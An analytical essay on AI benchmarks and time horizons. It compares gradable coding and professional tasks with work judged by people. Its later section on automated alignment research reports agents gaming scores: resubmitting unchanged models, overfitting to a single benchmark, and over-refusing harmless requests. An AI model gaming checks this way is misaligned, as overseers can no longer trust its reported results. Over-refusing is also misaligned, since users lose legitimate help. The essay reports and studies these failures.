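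Those counts take the best of many runs, so the average rates are lower. At launch, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate at 56%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Failed attempts typically still passed at least 90% of the tests. These scores probably understate what models can do now, because Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger ones. Epoch AI's regularly updated leaderboard leaves out the small programs and allows ten billion tokens and seven days per attempt, so its scores are not comparable with the original paper's.

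Epoch AI's main example is gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees. It has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, the rebuild cost about 40 cents to $3 for each hour of human work replaced.

The human time in this comparison is an estimate, since nobody timed a person on the task. Before the release, Adamczewski described the project's estimates of human time as guesses, and called his own figure for another program of similar size "extremely speculative". The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing on a rare case in a command for editing dates. Few users would notice the difference, but gotree remains unsolved under the benchmark's rule.

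The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the largest programs, but the developers, as quoted by Clark, say that Opus 4.7 "reimplemented" pkl, a configuration language from Apple with 61,000 lines of code. "Reimplemented" may be another loose description of a near-perfect result, or pkl may not belong to the largest category.

### Could the models have remembered the code?

All the target programs whose code Epoch AI has discussed are open source, so models have probably seen the originals in training. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs that models had memorised them. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on others that did, but Epoch AI acknowledges that memorisation may still have raised the scores by an unknown amount.

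In *ProgramBench*, a similar benchmark, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) made models write in a different programming language from the original, which rules out copying the code word for word. Scores fell noticeably for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but rose by 4.2% for each of three OpenAI models. These results are hard to explain by memory alone, since changing the language can also push a model towards one it handles better. MirrorCode also prescribes the language, and models rebuilt gotree in several. A model could still translate from memory or remember how the original was organised.

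### Greenblatt's estimate of the advantage

MirrorCode contains only checkable projects, so it cannot show how much easier they are than other work. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated the difference in the organisation's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026; "SWE" is software engineering). For software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need few new ideas, he puts the 50% time horizon at about 20 times the horizon on METR's suite. He had expected a factor of about 4, and thinks well over 100 is plausible. For randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, he thinks the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's suite.

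Applied to METR's 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6, the figures imply a horizon of about 240 hours, or six working weeks, on easily checked software and four to six hours on company tasks, a 40- to 60-fold difference. A published METR horizon would therefore be too long for company tasks and far too short for easily checked software.

In the invented project above, tests that catch 75% of mistakes allow a fourfold increase in length, and tests that catch 95% allow a 20-fold increase. A moderate error about how well models can check themselves could therefore have produced Greenblatt's large error about the horizon. He also expects horizons on these tasks to grow faster and faster, which the same arithmetic explains. Raising the share of mistakes caught from 90% to 95% doubles the length, and raising it from 95% to 97.5% doubles it again, though the improvement is half as large. A model that caught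 and repaired every mistake would have no limit on length.

Greenblatt's estimate is based on demonstrations rather than a sample of tasks. He had a system of agents work on two software projects that he thought would take a person 3 to 30 years each. It produced what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One result came close to or beat a large commercial program in some respects, but had bugs and missing features. The code was of low quality, a problem METR's maintainers also found in work that passed its tests. Greenblatt does not identify the projects. He also cites a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself, some results in cybersecurity, and then-unpublished results from METR and Epoch AI on rebuilding software. His estimate is therefore partly based on MirrorCode, so MirrorCode cannot independently confirm it.

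A 50% horizon is hard to estimate from this kind of evidence. A system that completes several months of a years-long project has made impressive progress, but METR would usually record a failure because the project is unfinished. People also choose which demonstrations to run and report. Greenblatt separately estimates that the horizon on these tasks was between a month and several years as of 1 March 2026. That is about 14 to 500 times METR's 12 hours, if "several" means three. He expects the task length at which models succeed 90% of the time to be far shorter. He gives no data for the factor of two or three on company tasks, though he says it does not seem to be growing quickly.

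### Who can do the checking

Greenblatt says he was surprised because he had not fully allowed for two separate benefits of tasks that are easy to check. Developers can train on them, and the model can keep improving its own work. In his account, the agents first write a set of tests and then keep changing the program until it passes. Several agents can write tests separately, so that a mistake in one set does not ruin the project. This works when tests are easy to write and take few resources to run, and when small repairs lead steadily towards a good result.

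He divides tasks into three levels. The examples here are added for illustration:

| Level | Who can check easily | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Easy and cheap to verify | Developer and model | Replacing a program that the model can run for comparison |
| Checkable in training and evaluation only | Developer | Answering a question when only the developer has the answer |
| Harder to check | Neither | Deciding which experiment a research team should run next |

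Greenblatt thinks that performance drops much more between the top two levels than between the bottom two. Developers can use RLVR at the top two levels, but it becomes difficult at the bottom one. If training were the main source of the advantage, most of the drop should come between the bottom two levels. His view therefore implies that self-checking during the task matters more than training.

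The estimated ratios fit this ordering if METR's suite belongs mostly in the middle and company work at the bottom. But the suite is mixed, and a model can test its own code on many of the tasks. Greenblatt also attributes much of the 20-fold difference to other features of the suite. Many of the tasks that models still fail there are not typical software work, and some are hard to improve on gradually.

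Two benchmarks can be equally easy to score and still differ greatly in how much of its own work the model can check. The selection gap may depend more on the feedback available to the model than on whether a program can score the finished work.

### Easy to check, or easy to split up?

One reply to Greenblatt's post questioned whether checking was the cause. Suppose an organisation had to rebuild a program with many engineers who each worked on it for only a few days. With a set of tests and the original program, a newcomer could pick a failing test, find out what the original does, add the missing behaviour, and run the other tests to make sure nothing had broken. The next person could then do the same. A project that would take one engineer a year might not require anyone to build up more than a few days' understanding of it.

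On this view, the models' horizon is a few days or a week, and the projects look longer because they can be split into short jobs. The commenter expected such a human team to write poor code and make many mistakes wherever the tests did not cover the work. The software that agents rebuilt has roughly this pattern of faults.

Greenblatt largely accepted the point and thought it reasonably likely that the horizon in this sense is only a few days. But he argued that the shorter figure should then not be read in the usual way, because a model that can match a team of people who are each replaced after a week may be far more useful than one that can only complete a week-long task.

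The two explanations overlap, because good tests help make a project easy to split up. They show each worker what is missing and whether a change has damaged someone else's work. To separate the causes, an evaluator could use tasks that are easy to divide but hard to check, such as translating an archive of letters, and tasks that are easy to check but hard to divide. Speeding up a program that experts have already tuned may be one of these, because it may depend on a single good idea.

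Greenblatt tried one task resembling the second example, an AI research problem with an easily checked result that was already well optimised. His agents made a few days' to just over a week's progress, much less than on the large software projects. They mostly adjusted details and were poor at choosing ideas to pursue. One task is weak evidence, but it suggests that a good check is not enough when the work cannot be done in small steps.

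### Two hundred programs and no complete solutions

Yang and colleagues reported much lower success rates than MirrorCode did. In May 2026 they gave nine models 200 programs to rebuild, from small utilities to FFmpeg (which processes video), the SQLite database and the PHP interpreter. No model passed all the tests for any program. Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. The next month, the same model led MirrorCode, fully solving 56% of its tasks.

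Program size cannot explain the zero result on ProgramBench. Although the benchmark includes very large programs such as FFmpeg and SQLite, its median program has 8,635 lines of code, about half as many as gotree, and its smallest has 212.

The models also had much of the same information. Yang and colleagues gave them the documentation and a copy of the original program that they could run but not read. Their audit found no test that used an undocumented option, and a model could have discovered any expected output by running the right command in the original. The main difference in feedback is that Yang and colleagues never showed the models the tests. A model had to decide for itself which commands to try, and it had no score showing that its program was incomplete.

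This may explain why the models stopped so early. Each run could last six hours and 1,000 steps, but in 98.1% of runs the model submitted its work before reaching a limit. GPT-5.4 typically used 17 commands and wrote nearly all its code in one go. Opus 4.7's runs cost an average of $3.81 per program, compared with $251 for gotree. A visible list of failing tests might have kept the models working. But Yang and colleagues also used each developer's default settings, and more reasoning effort alone would probably have helped. Six days after the paper's date, its co-author Lieret (2026) announced the first complete solution in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*. GPT-5.5 had succeeded at two higher reasoning-effort settings, once in C and once in Python.

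Scores may also depend on how complete the specification is. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gave models a full written description of each of 186 software projects, without showing them the tests or an original program. The 13 models still fully solved between 11.7% and 67.7% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 5 solved the most. Ding and colleagues checked that the descriptions covered every behaviour in the tests. They argue that near-zero scores on two earlier benchmarks of this type may partly reflect requirements that the models had no fair way to know.

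| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode | E2E-SWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Documentation and original program | Documentation, original program and example tests | Full written description |
| Tests the model can see | None | About two-thirds | None |
| Tests per task | 770 (median) | Hundreds to thousands | 38 (median) |
| Time limit | 6 hours | None in the original paper | 4 hours |
| Fully solved by Opus 4.6 | 0% | – | 22.6% |
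| Fully solved by Opus 4.7 | 0% | 56% | – |

Opus 4.6 was tested on both ProgramBench and E2E-SWE, so comparing its results on the two avoids differences between models. The original projects were similar in size, with medians of 8,635 and 7,360 lines. A model can evidently build a whole program without seeing the tests, at least when it has a complete description to check its work against.

The number of tests may account for some of the difference. If a program had an independent 0.5% chance of failing each test, it would pass all 38 tests 83% of the time, but all 770 only 2%. In practice one bug often causes many failures, so the real effect is smaller. Ding and colleagues also revised their tasks after studying models' failures, and used language models to decide whether the task or the solution was at fault. This removes unfair requirements, but may also have removed some fair ones that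 models found difficult.

No pair of these benchmarks isolates the effect of feedback, because the programs, tests and budgets all differ. A direct experiment would be fairly simple, since Epoch AI has published its agent software and 22 of the 25 MirrorCode programs. A researcher could run the same model on these programs with and without the visible tests and scoring tool. Requiring the model to use the same full budget in both cases would separate the effect of feedback from the effect of working longer.

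## Paid professional work judged by people

Programming and mathematics are a small part of paid work, and much of the rest has no obvious automatic check. To find out whether tasks that can be graded automatically give a misleading measure of AI capability, an evaluator needs to know which work the benchmarks leave out and how well models do that work when a competent person judges the result.

### Which work benchmarks leave out

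*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents with the American labour market. The researchers used O\*NET, a US government database that describes 1,016 occupations and their work activities. The benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks. The researchers sampled 10,288 of these, drawing from each large benchmark until further tasks added few new kinds of work. GPT-5 read each sampled task's instructions and assigned the task to every job family and work activity it involved. When two people checked 90 of the tasks, agreement was about 90%.

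The tasks fell overwhelmingly into the "computer and mathematical" family, which accounts for 7.6% of American employment. Several other families do most of their work on computers but hardly appear:

| Job family | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 13 of the 23 job families (56.5%). They cover 35 of the 41 work activities, but concentrate on two of them, getting information and working with computers. They rarely include activities that involve dealing with other people, although most jobs require them.

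Wang and colleagues think the imbalance exists because benchmark builders prefer fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to verify. That is plausible, but the researchers did not rate how verifiable each task was. AI researchers may also build programming tests because programming is the work they know best. The exact shares also depend on how tasks were sampled. One benchmark with 16,833 tasks contributed 300 to the analysis, the same number as many benchmarks with fewer than 1,000 tasks.

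Unbalanced coverage biases an estimate only if models do better on the work that benchmarks cover. Suppose that 80% of benchmark tasks are computer work, and that a model completes 70% of those and 30% of the others. Its overall score is 62%. If computer work were weighted at 7.6%, its share of employment, the score would be 33%. A model that completed half of each kind would score 50% under both weightings.

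Wang and colleagues have some evidence that agents' performance differs by type of activity. In records of agents' attempts, agents did best on self-contained activities and struggled more with finding information or coordinating with others. But the records came from different benchmarks and often from different agents, and a language model labelled the steps as successes or failures. A better test would have people judge models' work across many occupations.

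### Professional tasks that experts compare blind

OpenAI published such a test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), in the autumn of 2025. It covers 44 occupations, the mainly digital ones with the highest total wages in each of nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of American GDP apiece. Professionals from these occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished work, which might be a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

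The published results cover 220 of these tasks, five from each occupation. Another expert in the same occupation sees the request and ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a person. Each comparison takes over an hour. OpenAI collected three attempts per task from each model and had three experts grade every attempt. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, since models have recognisable styles and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

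Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best at launch. The experts judged 47.6% of its work as good as or better than the human professional's. Two equally good workers would each score 50% plus half the share of ties, so Opus 4.1 was somewhat below parity. Pairs of experts agreed on only 71% of comparisons. Random grading errors pull every score towards the middle. They make little difference to a score near 50% but would raise a weak model's score.

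The 47.6% is only an approximate acceptance rate because it counts wins and ties against professional work. An employer might accept work that came a close second, or reject both pieces. Comparison with real professional work is still a demanding standard.

Many of the faults were basic. Claude, Grok and Gemini most often lost because they had not fully followed the instructions, and Gemini and Grok frequently failed to provide a promised file. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. More than half of the PDFs it generated contained stray black squares.

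Patwardhan and colleagues then told GPT-5 to check its work thoroughly, including by converting its files to images and looking at them. The share of runs in which it inspected such images rose from 15% to 97%. The black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Experts' preference for GPT-5's work rose by 5 percentage points. A model can find some of its own mistakes in professional documents even when they have no automatic score, much as a coding agent does by running tests.

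OpenAI also trained a model to predict the experts' preferences. It agreed with them on 66% of comparisons, 5 percentage points below the agreement between experts. Patwardhan and colleagues offer the model as a cheaper option but still recommend human graders. The model also cannot grade every task in the set.

GDPval's tasks are tidier than most professional work. Each request contains all the necessary context, whereas employees often have to find out what a manager wants. The model can't ask questions, and OpenAI left out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people. The model did worse in a separate experiment that gave it less context. GDPval therefore measures how well models handle work that somebody has already specified carefully, even if no program can score the result.

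### Complete freelance projects

A month later, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) published *Remote Labor Index*, a test with far lower scores. It contains 240 complete projects, collected mostly from experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace. The researchers came from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies training data. The projects include architecture, product design, game development, animation, and audio and video production. Each comes with a written brief, the input files, and the freelancer's delivered work. The freelancers reported spending a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours per project, and the median price was $200.

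Three evaluators compare an agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether it passes. It passes if a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work and it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's did. Mazeika and colleagues first tried written rubrics for each project, but abandoned them because work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design.

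| Agent | Acceptable projects, out of 240 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% |

Only four projects separate the best agent from the worst, so the ranking is weak evidence of which agents are better. Manus had the highest rate, completing six of 240 projects, which is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 5%. Those six projects were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the $143,991 total.

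The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but two evaluators who each accepted 3% of the work at random would still agree 94% of the time, because they would both reject nearly everything. The evaluators agreed that most of the work was unacceptable, but the figure is little evidence of whether they could consistently identify the few successes.

People could recognize most of the failures without making subtle judgments of taste. Mazeika and colleagues found that 17.6% of the agents' deliverables had corrupted files, 35.7% were incomplete, 45.6% were of poor quality and 14.8% were inconsistent. Some had several of these faults. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and a house looked different from one 3D view to the next.

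A program could have detected some of these faults. If it caught every corrupted or incomplete deliverable and passed everything else, it would pass between 47% and 64% of the work, depending on how many deliverables were both corrupted and incomplete. People accepted at most 2.5% of any agent's work, so the grading gap would be more than 40 percentage points. A better check would narrow the gap, but almost every project would need a different one.

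The projects are not a random sample of freelance work either. Mazeika and colleagues started with Upwork's 64 categories and ended up with projects in 23. They excluded work that involves a team or conversations with the client, which would probably have been harder for the agents. But they also excluded back-end development, the programming behind a website or app, because evaluators could not easily inspect it in a web browser. Excluding it probably lowered the scores, since agents are comparatively good at programming.

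### Why the two scores differ so much

Both teams tested models from 2025, and developers have since released several stronger generations. The launch results are still useful for comparing how models performed on the two kinds of work at about the same time. Both teams tested GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Human time per task | 7 hours on average | 28.9 hours on average, median 11.5 |
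| Instructions | Full context in the request | Self-contained brief and input files |
| Feedback from a client | None | None |
| Judges | Experts in the occupation | Trained evaluators and subject experts |
| Time per judgement | Over an hour | 11 minutes on average |
| Human work labelled as such | No | Yes |
| Best result at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |

People judged the work in both tests, and neither test has an automatic score, so these features alone cannot explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index. Vague instructions don't explain them either, because Mazeika and colleagues checked that each brief and its files contained enough information to complete the project, and followed up with the freelancer when something was missing.

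Task length explains part of the difference. If GDPval's 47.6% is treated as the success rate on seven-hour tasks, the logistic formula for time horizons, with the usual β of 0.6, predicts 37% on tasks of 11.5 hours and 21% on tasks of 28.9 hours. For length alone to bring success down to 2.5%, the tasks would have to take people more than 400 hours. This rough calculation borrows its β from software tasks and uses a single length for each test, but these simplifications are unlikely to explain such a large shortfall.

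The judging conditions may also matter. The evaluators of freelance projects knew which work was human, so some may have judged the agents more harshly. But they had only a few minutes, which would make them more likely than GDPval's experts to miss a subtle fault and should raise the acceptance rate. Neither effect seems large enough to explain a 45-point difference when many of the deliverables were corrupted or unfinished.

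The kind of work is probably the most important remaining difference. Many GDPval tasks require documents or spreadsheets, which a model can read back as text or inspect as images, while many freelance projects require a film, a building design or a playable game. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents being unable to check such work and fix their mistakes. The successes only partly fit this explanation. Agents succeeded at reports and code for interactive charts, which they can check fairly easily, but also at sound effects and logos, where a specialised generator can produce most of the result in one step.

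These results make it hard to give a single figure for the selection gap. METR's maintainers accepted about 23% of the models' patches on SWE-bench, where all the tasks were gradable. Compared with that rate, the selection gap is about 20 points if the target work resembles the freelance projects, and about minus 25 if it resembles GDPval, which means that the gradable tasks were harder than GDPval's. Neither figure is a proper estimate, because the models, reviewers and standards all differed. But tasks that no program can score evidently range from fairly easy to almost impossible for the same generation of models, so the gap depends mainly on which of these tasks the evaluator cares about.

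### Automatic and judged scores in one benchmark

A benchmark that contains both kinds of scoring can at least give every model the same tools and set-up. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniStepBench*, assembled 233 tasks from 22 existing benchmarks and tested 42 models on them. Fixed rules score 125 of the tasks, an LLM judge scores 73, and the remaining 35 get a weighted mixture of the two. Liu and colleagues report accuracy by type of task rather than by method of scoring:

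| Type of task | Scoring | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, single step | 10 automatic, 10 mixed | 96.0 | 99.2 | 94.1 |
| Text, several steps | 64 automatic, 23 judged | 82.8 | 84.4 | 83.6 |
| Text, several steps with tools | 35 automatic, 20 judged | 70.6 | 65.0 | 59.8 |
| Images, single step | 20 judged | 70.0 | 75.0 | 90.0 |
| Images, several steps | 16 automatic, 10 judged | 94.2 | 92.3 | 75.0 |
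| Images, several steps with tools | 25 mixed | 67.6 | 53.2 | 42.4 |

Two of the six task types contain no fully automatic scoring. The three models' average scores are 13 to 19 points lower on those 45 tasks than on the other 188. Both types involve images and one also requires tools, so the difference may have nothing to do with the scoring method and is not clear evidence that automatically scored tasks are easier. There is no consistent pattern among the image tasks either. GPT-5.5 did best on the type that the LLM judge scored alone, while GPT-6 Astra did much better on the type with mostly automatic scoring.

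The scales also differ. Liu and colleagues told the LLM judge to give an average acceptable piece of work about 0.6 or 0.7 out of 1, whereas a correct answer to an automatically scored question normally gets full marks. If the judge followed that instruction, equally acceptable work would score 30 to 40 percentage points lower on judged tasks, making them look harder.

A more basic problem with using OmniStepBench to test the claim is that Liu and colleagues discarded every task for which they could not define a reliable scorer, so the benchmark contains no work that can't be graded reliably. Many of the judged tasks have a definite answer. On the single-step image questions, for example, the judge only has to decide whether the model's wording means the same as the stored answer. An automatic check could grade many of these questions if they were multiple choice.

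The published figures could still allow a somewhat better comparison. DeepSearchQA and WideSearch, two of the 22 sources, both require a model to gather information from many places online, but OmniStepBench grades one with an LLM judge and the other with rules. Comparing separate scores for these two would remove the difference between text and images, although a fair test would also need people to review both sets of answers by the same standard.

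### Real records and tasks adapted from benchmarks

For *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) built 240 tasks that test how well a model works in a small team. They based 94 on real records, such as aviation accident reports and published clinical cases, and adapted 146 from existing benchmarks and datasets. The adapted tasks were harder by an average of 10.4 percentage points (95% interval 6.2 to 14.4), which seems to contradict the idea that benchmarks are systematically easy.

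Code checks the final outcome of both kinds of task, however, so the comparison is about where tasks came from, not whether a program can score them. To make a real accident report checkable, Wu and colleagues had to turn it into a short scenario with scripted lines and a definite right outcome, which may have removed much of the original messiness.

The sources also supply different kinds of teamwork problem. Accident reports were the easiest source, and the two easiest skills in the benchmark were resisting pressure to do something unsafe and reporting misconduct. Many of the coding tasks came from ImpossibleBench, a dataset whose tests contradict the instructions to tempt models to cheat, so tasks adapted from it are difficult by design. Wu and colleagues also score a model only on tasks that it can solve alone. This is sensible for measuring teamwork, but it excludes the tasks that were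 too hard for the model, which removes some of the difference in difficulty that an evaluator would want to measure.

Scores on the two kinds of task ranked the models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means the same order). Someone could therefore use either kind to choose between models, but not to estimate how often a model will succeed, because a 10-point shift in every model's score leaves the ranking unchanged.

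Another comparison in the same benchmark keeps the underlying task and scoring method fixed. Each model works first alone with all the facts, then in a team where nothing goes wrong, and finally with a teammate who causes a problem. Gemini 4 Argon scored 96.8% with the cooperative team and 76.6% with the difficult teammate. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 86.1% to 39.4%. Evidently, a program can still score a task when its designers add a social difficulty that makes models do much worse.

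The drop is even larger in the negotiation tasks, where two parties divide some goods and a program can calculate which split has the highest combined value. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic always found that split when they worked alone and could see what each side needed. They found it in 84% of runs with a cooperative teammate, but in only 14% when the teammate pushed for a worse deal and threatened to leave. In a related experiment on noticing colleagues' unspoken needs, three models took the initiative in 92% of runs on a quiet working day and 72% on a busy one.

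These drops do not show that models are worse than people at such work. Thirteen of the negotiation tasks come from recorded human negotiations, and only one of the human pairs reached the best joint deal. The leading models reached it in 24% of runs on the same tasks. But the people were bargaining for their own points, while the models were aiming for the best joint deal. To find out whether difficult teammates hurt models more than people, Wu and colleagues would have to give people the models' goal and put them in both kinds of team.

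## Research with and without a numerical target

AI research includes both work that a program can score and work that only other researchers can judge. Two studies from 2026 each gave agents a different one of these kinds of work, and both used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did very well when they had a score to raise and badly when they had to answer an open question.

### Raising a safety score

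*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes work at Anthropic in which agents looked for ways to train ten alignment failures out of small open models. An alignment failure is behavior contrary to what a model's developers intend. The ten include deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (obeying a harmful request because somebody has disguised it).

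For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, used it to train the target model for about half an hour on one GPU, and sent the result to a separate program that returned a score. The agents could read one another's code and results. Running Claude cost about $4 per agent per hour, so the work on each failure cost at most about $960, not counting the GPUs.

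The score measures how much of the distance to a perfect result the training has covered on each benchmark:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, so neglecting any one benchmark would pull the score down sharply. Shares of 80%, 80% and 5% have an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of only 32%, and a single zero makes the whole score zero. Some benchmarks use fixed rules and others use an LLM judge, but either way the agents got a number quickly, without anyone having to read their work.

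People made many of the important decisions before the agents started. They chose the failures and the target models, and they accepted a benchmark only after inspecting about 25 of its examples and 25 responses. They also banned the agents from using benchmark data or copying the behaviour of a stronger model. Another copy of Claude checked each method's code for violations.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Most of the gains also remained when measured with Petri, a tool in which one language model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a judge scores the worst moment of the conversation.

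For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for people. However, the 20% is an average over six people's proposals, while the 85% comes from the best methods the agents found in several runs. Anthropic also says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one, which would mean the best human proposal closed roughly 60–70% of the gap.

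The researchers also never saw a score and could not revise their proposals. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea, so their earliest attempts were evidently worse. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They note that the best of about 150 noisy scores is biased upwards, and that researchers at the leading laboratories might have produced stronger ideas with more time and better incentives.

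### Where the score and the goal came apart

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when agents have only one benchmark to work on. One team tried to stop a model from following instructions hidden in the documents it reads. The team closed 71% of the gap on its own benchmark but only 2% on another test of the same failure, and on a third the model got worse. In a similar experiment with jailbreaks, some methods did well by making the model refuse almost everything. One model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. On one benchmark, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for those that passed.

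The main runs used several benchmarks to prevent this, but a higher score still did not always mean better behaviour. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 on Petri's ten-point scale, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking lowered the score to 5.4, and the winning method lowered it to 5.7. Moving from the middle to the top of the ranking brought no visible benefit outside the benchmarks, although the researchers audited too few methods to be sure.

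The check for damage to other abilities was also weak, since it could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores on a test of following precise instructions fell in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop on its own could be noise, but it is unlikely that all ten scores fell by chance, even though several of the models had the same starting point.

Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks, and that they caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in case it scored higher by chance. They first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, where they wrote that an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible human, determines whether a fix works. The revised version drops "Reliably" from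 the title and refers only to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", which is more accurate because fallible people chose the benchmarks.

### Two open questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents could not have looked up the findings. An author of each original paper, who had spent months on the question, then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

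One question was whether researchers can separate a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate because the data have changed. The detector has to work without the correct answers and ignore changes that don't reduce accuracy.

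Each agent had six days, rented GPUs, full internet access and $3,000 to spend on Claude. People intervened three times. They worked around a bug in the agent software, extended the original deadline by a day, and asked for a more readable rewrite. Otherwise the agents did all the engineering themselves, including repairing crashed GPU machines, running hundreds of experiments and typesetting the papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck on errors it could not resolve.

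The reviewers gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 (reject) and the detector paper 1 (strong reject). Both agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' early ones. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned them within hours, and presented the failures as findings. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five.

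The agent working on the detector tried several signals from inside the model, none of which worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent then proposed a detector that uses only the model's predictions, which Nguyen considered a copy of published methods. On real data, this detector had a 60% chance of rating a harmful change above a harmless one, compared with 50% for guessing.

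David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the other paper and found the traits hand-picked and the writing nearly impenetrable. He also objected to the main measurement. The agent had trained a model on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then counted the cheerful words it used. That count could rise without any deeper change in personality. The agent had not been given a numerical target and had made a poor one for itself.

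### Could a program have caught the faults?

A program could have caught a few of these problems. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit by running onto a tenth page, which is enough for NeurIPS to reject a paper without review. The personality paper had no visualizations in its main text, while the human version had 15. But shortening the papers and adding charts would not have fixed the flawed experiments.

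Part of the detector question could also have had a numerical target. An evaluator could collect real datasets on which a model's accuracy had fallen and others on which it hadn't, hide them from the agent, and measure how well the detector tells them apart. That would have exposed the weak detector immediately and let the agent improve it by trial and error. But the question also asked for a theoretical justification and for a method that depends on how this type of model works, and a score on datasets measures neither. How easy a research project is to grade therefore depends partly on how much of the original question the evaluator is willing to drop.

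LLM judges found many of the important faults. The agents could send drafts to a reviewing subagent, which never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. Its final reviews listed the hand-picked traits and the unjustified conclusion about signals alongside many minor complaints. Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues cannot tell how accurate the stricter reviewer was, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have the same record.

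Both agents responded to criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of fixing the faults. Neither started again, although both finished with more than half of their API budget unspent. The agents in the safety study could see from the scores which of two methods was better, whereas a run of "weak reject" verdicts shows that something is wrong but helps much less in choosing what to try next.

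### Why the pair is suggestive but not conclusive

The contrast is what one would expect if gradability matters. The model was the same, and its engineering was good in both studies. Developers can also use RLVR to train models on scored tasks, whereas choosing a research direction belongs at the hardest-to-check end of Greenblatt's ordering. But the studies differed in almost everything else:

| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
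|---|---|---|
| Task | Reduce ten known failures | Answer two open questions |
| Feedback | A score for each trained model | Written reviews from AI tools |
| Attempts | About 150 methods per failure | One final paper per question |
| Final judge | Fixed rules and LLM judges | An author of the original paper |
| Standard | Better than the untrained model and human proposals | Acceptance at a leading conference |
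| Time people had | Up to eight hours, with no feedback | Months |

The difference in standards could account for much of the contrast. A method can improve a safety score without being new enough to publish. LLM judges gave the winning methods for two of the failures novelty scores of 39 and 42 out of 100. Conference reviewers never assessed these methods as papers and might have rejected them too.

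The two studies also cannot show that gradable research is easier for models *relative to people*, because neither shows how well people would do under the agents' conditions. People in the safety study had less time than the agents and no scores to learn from, while the researchers who wrote the NeurIPS papers had far more time than the agents.

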